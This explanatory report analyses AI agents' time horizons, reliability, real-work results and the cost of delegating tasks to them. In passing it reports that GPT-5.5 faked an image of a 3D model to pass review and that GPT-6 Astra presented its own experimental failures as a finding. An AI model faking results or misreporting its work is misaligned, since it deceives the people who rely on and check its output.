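| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% | 35% | 6% |

However many times the user retries, the success rate can't exceed two thirds. After one failure, the next attempt has only a one-in-six chance of success, and after two failures, one in ten. The same pattern helps with recurring tasks, because after one success, the next attempt at the same task has a five-in-six chance of success.

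Retrying is thus worthwhile when the agent failed by bad luck and a person or test can recognise a good result. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of several attempts succeeded. When the agent fails a task every time, the user has to change something, such as the instructions, the size of the task or the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which examines agents that operate ordinary computer programs, traces unreliable results to randomness during execution, ambiguous task descriptions and variation in the agent's behaviour. Of these, ambiguity is the easiest for a user to fix. The paper also warns that solving a task once is no evidence of reliability, and compares agents by whether they succeed in all of several runs.

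On METR's tasks, requiring several successes shortens the horizon less than a simple calculation would suggest. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. Applied to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, either ratio would give just under an hour. The simple calculation, which assumes that all tasks of the same length have the same chance of success and that every run is independent, would give about 18 minutes from METR's curve for GPT-5.

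The differences between tasks also make "80% horizon" ambiguous. It can mean the length at which an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, easy and hard together, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall more gradually with length, so the 80% horizon is shorter for the mix than for a typical task. Zhao reports that Moss (2026) found that the two differ by about a factor of ten. A user who can't tell in advance whether a task is unusually hard for AI should rely on the shorter figure.

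Knowing in advance which tasks an agent will fail would therefore help a great deal. If GPT-5's users could have identified the third that it always failed and done those tasks themselves, its success rate on the tasks they gave it would have risen from 50% to 75% with no improvement in the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this quality predictability, and measures it by how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It also measures consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the conditions, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that a failure does. In early 2026, the paper found that these qualities were improving more slowly than accuracy, that models from all the leading companies had similar profiles, and that consistency and predictability most needed work. This is consistent with the steady growth of 80% horizons, because an agent can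 complete longer tasks without getting better at telling which ones it will fail.

### Repeated runs and the hazard rate

Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the hazard rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same rate, because both require getting through two hours at that rate. The curve for two successes is then the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the hazard rate falls during a task, starting again is riskier than continuing, so two one-hour successes are less likely than one two-hour success and the shift is more than one doubling. If the hazard rate rises, the shift is less than one doubling.

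METR's public data contain 41,629 runs on TH1.0 and 24,008 on TH1.1. Runs launched together may agree only because they shared a technical fault, so Zhao also compared runs launched at different times. In those comparisons, the shift for GPT-5 on TH1.0 was 0.3 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. The interval was below one for each of the five strongest models on that task set. A falling hazard rate would produce an interval entirely above one, and no model on either task set had such an interval.

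The evidence for a rising hazard rate is weaker on TH1.1, where only three of the five strong models with enough runs at different times had intervals below one. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strong models had an interval below one. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that METR's curve has the right shape, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. None of these assumptions can be verified with METR's data.

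Even if they all hold, the result has two possible explanations. Mistakes may build up during a run, making later steps more likely to fail. Or longer tasks may be made up of harder work, so that an hour of a ten-hour project is more difficult than a one-hour task. To tell these apart, researchers need to observe the same kind of task at several lengths.

### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *The illusion of diminishing returns*. They gave each language model a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and the steps never became harder, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the length of the run.

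If every step succeeds with the same probability p and no mistake can be repaired, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. This is Ord's half-life, counted in steps. It is fewer than 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* takes its title from this effect. Benchmarks of short questions can suggest that progress is slowing while the tasks models can finish are quickly getting longer.

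In the experiment, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had been almost perfect on the first step. Accuracy also fell during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes on later turns. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected.

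These results show that mistakes can build up, as in the first explanation of Zhao's result. But the strongest models in METR's data, such as o3 and GPT-5, are reasoning models, a kind that was largely immune to this effect. If the hazard rate does rise for them, harder work in longer tasks may be the more likely cause. Adding up numbers is very different from software engineering, though, so these results are only weak evidence for that explanation.

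The formula also assumes that every mistake is fatal. An agent working on a program can run it, notice a mistake and fix it. If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes therefore lengthens the tasks it can complete as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would.

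## Testing whether the horizon holds on real work

All the horizons so far come from self-contained software and research tasks that a program can score, and most paid work is less tidy. To find out how well the horizons apply to other work, researchers have tested agents on tasks increasingly unlike METR's benchmark, from exam questions in other fields to the work that AI companies' staff give to agents.

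### Other fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 METR study, Kwa and Cheng estimated horizons on existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. Many of these benchmarks publish only an overall score, so they estimated the horizon from that score and the range of task lengths. For example, if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 minutes and an agent passes half the tasks, its horizon is about 10 minutes. This method is cruder than fitting a curve to results on individual tasks, and Kwa and Cheng regarded each benchmark's result as noisy.

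In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, similar to their horizons on METR's own tasks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen, as a person does with a mouse, but those horizons were growing about as fast. If horizons in both groups double every four months, models are about two years behind on the computer-use tasks. The exception was self-driving, where the horizon of Tesla's software doubled only about once every 20 months.

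The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured task length in cybersecurity. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025, and estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months.

In WeirdML, a benchmark by Håvard Tveit Ihle, models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. Ihle's time-horizon estimates rise from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every five months. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take people, and nobody timed people doing them, so the 38 hours is much less certain than the growth rate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours.

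| Field | Best horizon | Measured in | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, competitive programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | mid-2025 | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | about 2 minutes | mid-2025 | similar |
| Self-driving | – | mid-2025 | about 20 months |
| Cybersecurity | over an hour | mid-2025 | about 8 months |
| Machine learning on unusual data (WeirdML) | about 38 hours | February 2026 | about 5 months |

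These figures predate the latest models, but they suggest that the growth rate carries over to other fields better than the horizon itself. Someone delegating work outside software can expect agents to improve steadily, even without knowing how long a task they can do today.

In some fields, task length may not be a useful measure. Kwa and Cheng found that models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a video's length is a poor guide to how hard a question about it is. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found something similar for office work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had people judge models' output on tasks from their own occupations, using more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue. Models from the second quarter of 2024 produced acceptable work about half the time on tasks of three to four hours. GPT-4o, released that quarter,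 had a horizon of under ten minutes on METR's software tasks.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point by hours, and a three-hour horizon hardly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. The results therefore don't show that the models of 2024 were twenty times better at office work than at programming. Fithian counts both studies as critiques of the idea that time horizons are meaningful outside software. He and Nguyen recommend that anyone who proposes a horizon for a new kind of work also plot how difficulty for AI changes with human time. The horizon means little if the two are only weakly related.

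### Messy conditions

To find out how much messiness matters within software, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work messy and counted how many each of their longer tasks had. The properties included mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes while the agent is working, instructions that don't explain how the result will be judged, and a need to coordinate with others in real time.

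The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. An agent that succeeds half the time on a typical METR task would therefore succeed only about a quarter of the time on a task that takes a person just as long but scores three points higher.

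That line cannot hold at a score of 12, where it would predict a negative success rate. METR had no tasks that messy, so there is no evidence about how steep the decline is there. The scores also reflect the researchers' judgment, and messier tasks may be harder for reasons that aren't on the list.

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. Models did worse on the messier half, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. As with other fields, messiness seems to shorten the horizon without much affecting how fast it grows.

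### When people judge the result

A program can check whether code passes a test, but it is much worse at checking whether a colleague would want to keep the code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR compared the two standards using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. When people reviewed its work as a whole, they judged none of it ready to merge into the projects.

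The code often worked, but it lacked tests of its own, didn't follow the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain. METR estimated that even code that passed every test needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. This code failed to meet the maintainers' standards, but it might still have saved someone time.

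A larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, used newer agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified decided whether they would accept 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by human programmers, without being told which were which. METR included the human changes to allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

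After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem despite passing the tests.

A standard like this can eliminate an agent's 50% horizon, not just shorten it. Suppose maintainers accept half of the changes that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. An agent that passes the tests on nearly all short tasks, and on a smaller share of longer ones, would then succeed slightly less than half the time on short tasks and less often on longer ones, so it would not reach 50% at any length. In practice, maintainers probably accept a larger share of very small changes, but halving the acceptance rate can still reduce the measured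 horizon by far more than half.

METR did not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected gets comments and tries again. The agents also had no reason to aim for anything beyond passing the tests, and telling an agent about a project's standards may improve its results. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now.

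### Tasks that need judgment

Reviewers can roughly agree on what good code looks like, but it is harder to say what makes a good research idea. Much of the work that AI companies most want to automate is similarly hard to judge, so Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks without checkable answers in the update where they reported the 27-hour horizon.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

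However, the models are improving on the first of these tasks. METR rates the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems at odds with the statement that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet METR's bar for a competent attempt but still not be one its researchers would use.

METR had already tried a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it spent ten working days testing Opus 5.5 before release. The argument-scoring task of November is probably the same or similar. The September evaluation, which METR (2026) summarised in Anthropic's documentation for the model, used only five tasks, including a speed contest in training a small language model.

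An earlier test shows more clearly what poor judgment looks like in practice. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

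There are only a few of these tasks, and their scores depend on the taste of a small group of researchers, so different judges might set the bar elsewhere. "Borderline above the bar" is a rating of quality that can't be converted into hours, so it can't be plotted on the chart of time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that models are further behind people in judgment than in programming, and that their judgment has improved over the past year.

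### What OpenAI's agents finish

AI companies can observe something that METR can't, which is how agents do on the tasks that people actually give them. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published such data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated research tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

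| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives rough horizons. The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of failure were 1.17 (0.54/0.46) at 2.8 hours and 1.86 (0.65/0.35) at 5.7 hours. The odds rose by a factor of 1.58 when task length doubled, so β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

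By this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. These numbers are very rough, because each pair of horizons is calculated from only two percentages, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. But the 50% horizons are close enough to the data to be useful. On the best available benchmark, the 50% horizon in November was up to 27 hours, about 12 times as long as on OpenAI's own work.

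OpenAI explained how it makes such estimates in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI agent reads the records of the researchers' sessions and classifies each task as a success, a failure or uncertain. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people doing its tasks. OpenAI also has no fixed test for success.

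OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could change the results substantially. Suppose 100 of 200 tasks have a clear outcome, and 46 of those succeed. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 100 succeeded. OpenAI also drops any point on its charts based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With exactly 50 sessions, a 46% success rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction from chance alone.

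According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If the share was similar in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would imply a success rate of over 70% when people could help. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was stuck, since the researcher may have changed the goal halfway or answered a question that a better request would have made unnecessary. METR's agents never get such help, but they start with complete instructions.

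Success varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A researcher can therefore learn more about an agent's chance of success from the type of task than from the average success rate.

The average success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose their success rates stay at 79% on checks and 25% on coding tasks. If checks go from 20% to 60% of the tasks that staff delegate, overall success rises from 36% to 57%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agents did more of every type of work, with especially notable increases in monitoring runs and giving technical help.

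Staff also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate if the agents stayed the same. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this effect, but a two-hour task from October may still be harder than one from March. OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. To separate these explanations, it would have to run the March and October agents on the same tasks.

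OpenAI's other figures measure activity rather than ability. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, more than ten times as much as before. This figure adds up the running time of several agents working at once, whether or not they succeed, so a day of failed half-hour tasks could produce the same total.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, using human judges. It is a research group of ordinary size, so its tasks may be more typical of office work than those of an AI company. In February, Anson Ho tried to automate several parts of his job at Epoch, and the AI failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the test to five categories of the group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored each result against a list of requirements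 an employee would have to meet.

In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the work.

A person has to look closely at such results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but put far too much into a single chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or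 learning a style from examples.

The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of overall ability. None met the standard for employees. But Epoch has already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

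A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post compared the results with the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours, and METR's curve for GPT-5 predicts about a 21% success rate on software tasks of that length. GPT-5's rate on the freelance projects was about one-twelfth of that. The projects included design, video and architecture, so the gap reflects the combined effects of other fields, messier work and human judges. Both results are out of date as measures of what agents can do, but the gap is a reason for caution when applying a software horizon to a different job.

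### Naam's argument

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data from real work show that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. He argues that researchers used benchmarks because they had nothing better. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out most of the mess of real work. OpenAI and Google now publish data on how agents do on their staff's tasks, and Naam thinks forecasters should use that data instead.

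Google's figures come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares both companies' 80% horizons with those that benchmarks would imply. For 1 September 2026, he puts the benchmark figure for the best model at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes on METR's curve for October.

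When Naam matches the comparison to the models each company used, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. They are 111 and 114 when measured against the forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicts, so the gap is widening.

If Naam is right, a company that plans around METR's chart will delegate tasks that are far too long and expect agents to improve much faster than they do. His argument has drawn several replies, some of which he lists and answers.

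Naam derived the benchmark figure in this comparison, 26.7 hours, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between that index and METR's horizons. METR did not measure it. As Fithian notes, the index has no natural unit. Converting it to hours requires assuming that the relationship found in earlier models still holds for much stronger ones.

METR's measurements suggest that this assumption made the gap look too large. On METR's new tasks, the best public models' 80% horizon in November was probably about three to seven hours, which is well short of 26.7 hours and 15 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's matched ratio of 33 is within this range, but his ratio of 133 is not. The *AI 2027* ratios compare real work with a forecast, so they can show that the scenario was too optimistic without showing anything wrong with METR's measurements.

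Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other firms. Naam has little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for this and for its redactions in METR's assessment. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is well ahead, and even if it is, OpenAI's and Google's results still describe what their own agents do.

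### Impossible tasks and insider time

The reply about impossible tasks weakens Naam's comparison more. METR made sure that a person could complete each of its tasks with the instructions provided, but nobody does this for ordinary work. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for an improvement that turns out not to exist, and neither an agent nor a person can succeed at these tasks.

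Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about 5.5. The 50% horizon falls by only about a third, because the agent needs to succeed at just 59% of the possible tasks. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%, so its 80% horizon would stay at zero however much it improved.

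Impossible tasks could also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon has hardly grown while its 50% horizon has. As agents approach the highest success rate these tasks allow, further improvement shows up mostly on longer tasks. But unreliable agents would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from OpenAI's figures which explanation is right. OpenAI could find out by giving people a sample of the failed tasks and seeing how many they complete.

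The companies' samples aren't random either, because staff choose what to delegate. They may keep the quick jobs, which take longer to explain than to do, and the hardest ones, which they don't trust an agent with. They may also hand over jobs they have already failed at. The success rate on delegated tasks could therefore be higher or lower than it would be on the company's work as a whole. The figure is still informative for someone who delegates in the same way, but it doesn't measure how much of the company's work agents could do.

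METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would take. OpenAI says only that it estimates the time a human would take, and if that human is one of its own researchers, the same task would be much shorter on its scale. In METR's small test on its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same were true at OpenAI, its 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's time, with METR's 27 hours near the middle of that range.

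The test covered only a few problems, so it is far from proving that the gap disappears. But the effect is larger than most other sources of error. The systematic mistakes in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is too little to explain a twelvefold gap alone.

Naam's claim about levels therefore still holds in practice. At OpenAI in October, agents working alone finished slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. A manager who had read that agents have a 27-hour horizon and so handed over a day's work would have been disappointed most of the time. It would matter little to that manager whether the cause was an impossible request, missing background or a weakness in the agent. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on those in METR's original set.

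His claim that the data contradict the benchmark trend is much weaker. On OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than METR's long-run average of seven months, and changes in what staff delegate could explain either difference. The 80% horizon barely grew, which is more worrying for anyone who needs reliable agents. But that result rests on a few months of data and on tasks that nobody has shown to be possible, so it is too early to treat it as a trend.

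## Deciding which tasks to delegate, and at what length

An unreliable agent can still be useful. Delegating a task saves time if briefing the agent, checking its work and making up for its failures take a person less time than doing the task by hand. Delegation can therefore save time on a four-hour task even if the agent succeeds only half the time, but may not save any on a five-minute task even if the agent succeeds 96% of the time.

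### A delegation rule

The following rule is only an illustration, and its costs are invented. Suppose a task would take someone time T by hand. To delegate it, that person spends time b on briefing the agent and time c on checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices, throws the work away and does the task by hand. Delegating then takes b + c + (1 − p)T of human time on average, instead of T, so it saves:

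T − b − c − (1 − p)T = pT − b − c

This example assumes that briefing the agent, which means writing instructions and supplying background, takes 10 minutes for any task. The checking time, c, is how long a person needs to judge whether the work is good enough, and is set at 15% of T. The agent has a four-hour horizon, and its chance of success, p, comes from METR's success curve with β set to 0.8, close to GPT-5's value. On a four-hour task, p is 50%, so the saving is half of 240 minutes, minus 10 for briefing and 36 for checking, or 74 minutes.

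| Task length | Chance of success | Saving if the person catches every failure | Saving if the person misses one failure in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | −6 minutes | −6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 75% | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 4 hours | 50% | 74 minutes | −22 minutes |
| 16 hours | 25% | 84 minutes | about −8 hours |
| 40 hours | 14% | −42 minutes | about −28 hours |

On very short tasks, briefing the agent takes longer than doing the work. Under these assumptions, delegation starts to save time when a task is about 13 minutes long. On very long tasks, the person has to check a lot of work that is probably wrong, and delegation stops saving time at about 33 hours.

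The best task length to delegate depends on how much work there is to hand over. The saving per task is largest for ten-hour tasks, at about 95 minutes, even though the agent completes only a third of them. But that is only 16% of the task's length, while the person saves 26 minutes, or 44%, on a one-hour task. Someone with a long list of tasks should therefore start with those that take about an hour.

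Observed success rates can be used instead of the curve. At the 46% that The Rundown AI reports for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, delegating a three-hour task would save about 46 minutes, assuming the same time overhead. The rule underestimates the saving when a failed attempt contains something useful, since repairing it may take much less time than starting again.

### Failures that nobody notices

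The last column of the table assumes that the person misses one failure in five, and that each missed failure takes up 5T of people's time instead of the T needed to redo the task. For example, a faulty calculation might go into a report, and colleagues might spend days on work that depends on it. Each missed failure adds 4T, so the average time saved falls by 0.2 × (1 − p) × 4T, which is 12 minutes on a one-hour task and 96 minutes on a four-hour one.

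The agent and its horizon are the same as before, but the longest task worth delegating falls from 33 hours to three. The largest saving per task is now only about 16 minutes, on tasks that take an hour and a half. Long tasks are affected most because the agent fails at them more often and each missed failure wastes more time.

An undetected mistake in a script that someone will run once may do no harm, while one in a payment system may do damage equivalent to hundreds of times T. For work like the payment system, the delegator needs an agent whose 99% or 99.9% horizon is long enough, and nobody can measure those horizons well.

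More careful checking can be worth the time. If the person spent 72 minutes instead of 36 checking a four-hour task, and so caught every failure, delegation would save 38 minutes rather than lose 22.

### Cheap checks and their limits

Under this rule, delegating is worthwhile only if checking takes no longer than pT − b. For the example agent, that limit is 35 minutes on a one-hour task, 110 minutes on a four-hour task, and about 5 hours 20 minutes on a 40-hour task, which isn't long for reviewing a week's work.

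If an automatic check took no human time and never made a mistake, delegating the 40-hour task would save those 5 hours 20 minutes, even though the agent fails 86% of the time. Some work comes close to this, such as making a program run twice as fast without changing its output, because a computer can time the new version and compare the outputs. If the agent fails, the person loses only the briefing time and the cost of computing.

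Most automatic checks are less dependable. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A delegator who relies on such tests alone spends little effort on checking but misses many failures.

An AI judge has a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one that opened an agent's work in real applications, alongside a human professional's, and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, but it then greatly overestimated how much of two newer models' work people would accept. A judge strict enough for one generation of agents may therefore be too lenient for the next, whose mistakes look more convincing. In one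 case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D model, and someone who looked only at the picture would have missed the failure.

### Splitting a task

Splitting the task can also make checking more effective. Suppose the four-hour task divides into four one-hour parts, and the person checks each part before the agent starts the next. If each part is as easy as a separate one-hour task, delegation saves about 104 minutes instead of 74. If the person misses one failure in five, splitting turns a loss of 22 minutes into a gain of almost an hour, as long as a missed failure in one part doesn't spoil the others.

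Splitting a task helps only because the work can be checked between the parts, as in Ord's half-life model, so the best places to split are where checking is easy. An agent moving a customer database to a new format could stop after writing the conversion rules, which a colleague can read in a few minutes, and again after converting a hundred records, which a program can compare with the originals. Other tasks have no such points. In Cotra's example of an hour spent on one failing test, there is nothing to check until the test passes.

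Each split also loses context, because an agent starting a new part doesn't know what the previous run learned unless someone, or the agent itself, wrote it down. If this doubles the briefing time to 20 minutes per part, the saving on the four-hour task falls to about 64 minutes, less than without splitting. With these numbers, splitting into four saves more time than not splitting only if it adds less than about eight minutes of human time per part.

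There is little direct evidence on how much context is lost when a task is split, but missing context is a common problem even within a single session. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people most often interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

### The delegator's own time, and the cost of computing

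The rule uses T both for the time a newcomer would take, which affects the chance of success, and for the time the delegator would take, which determines the saving. These times can differ greatly. In METR's small test, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Suppose a maintainer could do a newcomer's one-hour task in 12 minutes. The agent still succeeds 75% of the time, but each success saves the maintainer only 12 minutes. The average saving is 9 minutes per task, less than the 10 minutes that briefing alone takes. People therefore gain least from delegating the work they know best, unless they can brief the agent very quickly.

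The delegator can also include the cost of computing in the rule by converting it into human time. At $150 an hour, $185 of computing is worth 74 minutes, which would cancel the saving on the four-hour task. Routine work usually costs much less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set no limits on its developers' use of AI. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, and each developer produced about 44 pull requests. That is roughly $19 per pull request, or about 8 minutes of a $150-an-hour developer's time. Monthly spending per developer had risen quickly, from $42 the previous July.

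Open-ended research can cost far more. In July, METR (2026) published a way to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. Its example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. At that price, an agent that spent $10,000 would have to make training about 4% faster to match a person. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and they made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

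### Keeping several agents busy

The rule ignores the agent's running time, which is reasonable only if the person can do something else while the agent works. Suppose the agent works five times as fast as a person, so a four-hour task takes it 48 minutes. Someone who waits for the result saves 26 minutes rather than 74. On the 16-hour task, the wait is 192 minutes, which turns a saving of 84 minutes into a loss of 108.

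Researchers in human–robot interaction studied the same problem long before AI agents could write software. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", roughly how long it can work usefully while its operator ignores it. They also measured how much of the operator's attention the robot takes. The number of robots one person can operate at once is called the "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes.

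The basic formula is easy to derive. If an agent works unattended for time u and then needs a person's attention for time a, it takes up a out of every u + a minutes of that person's time. One person can therefore keep (u + a)/a agents busy, which is the same as:

fan-out = 1 + u/a

An agent that works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 1 + 50/10, or six. An agent that stops every five minutes with a question that takes five minutes to answer has a fan-out of 1 + 5/5, or two. The two agents might have the same time horizon and differ only in their permissions or instructions.

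The formula gives an upper limit because people lose time when they switch between tasks, and agents don't finish at convenient intervals, so some will sit idle while others get attention. An agent waiting for an answer loses only time, but one that has misunderstood the task may spend the rest of its run on useless work.

In the delegation example, fan-out is low. The agent runs for 48 minutes on a four-hour task, and briefing and checking take 46 minutes, so one person can keep about two agents busy. But the person also has to redo the half of the tasks that fail, which adds an average of 120 minutes per task. This raises attention time to 166 minutes and lowers fan-out to 1.3. However many agents this person uses, they can finish at most one four-hour task every 166 minutes, or about three in an eight-hour day, compared with two without agents.

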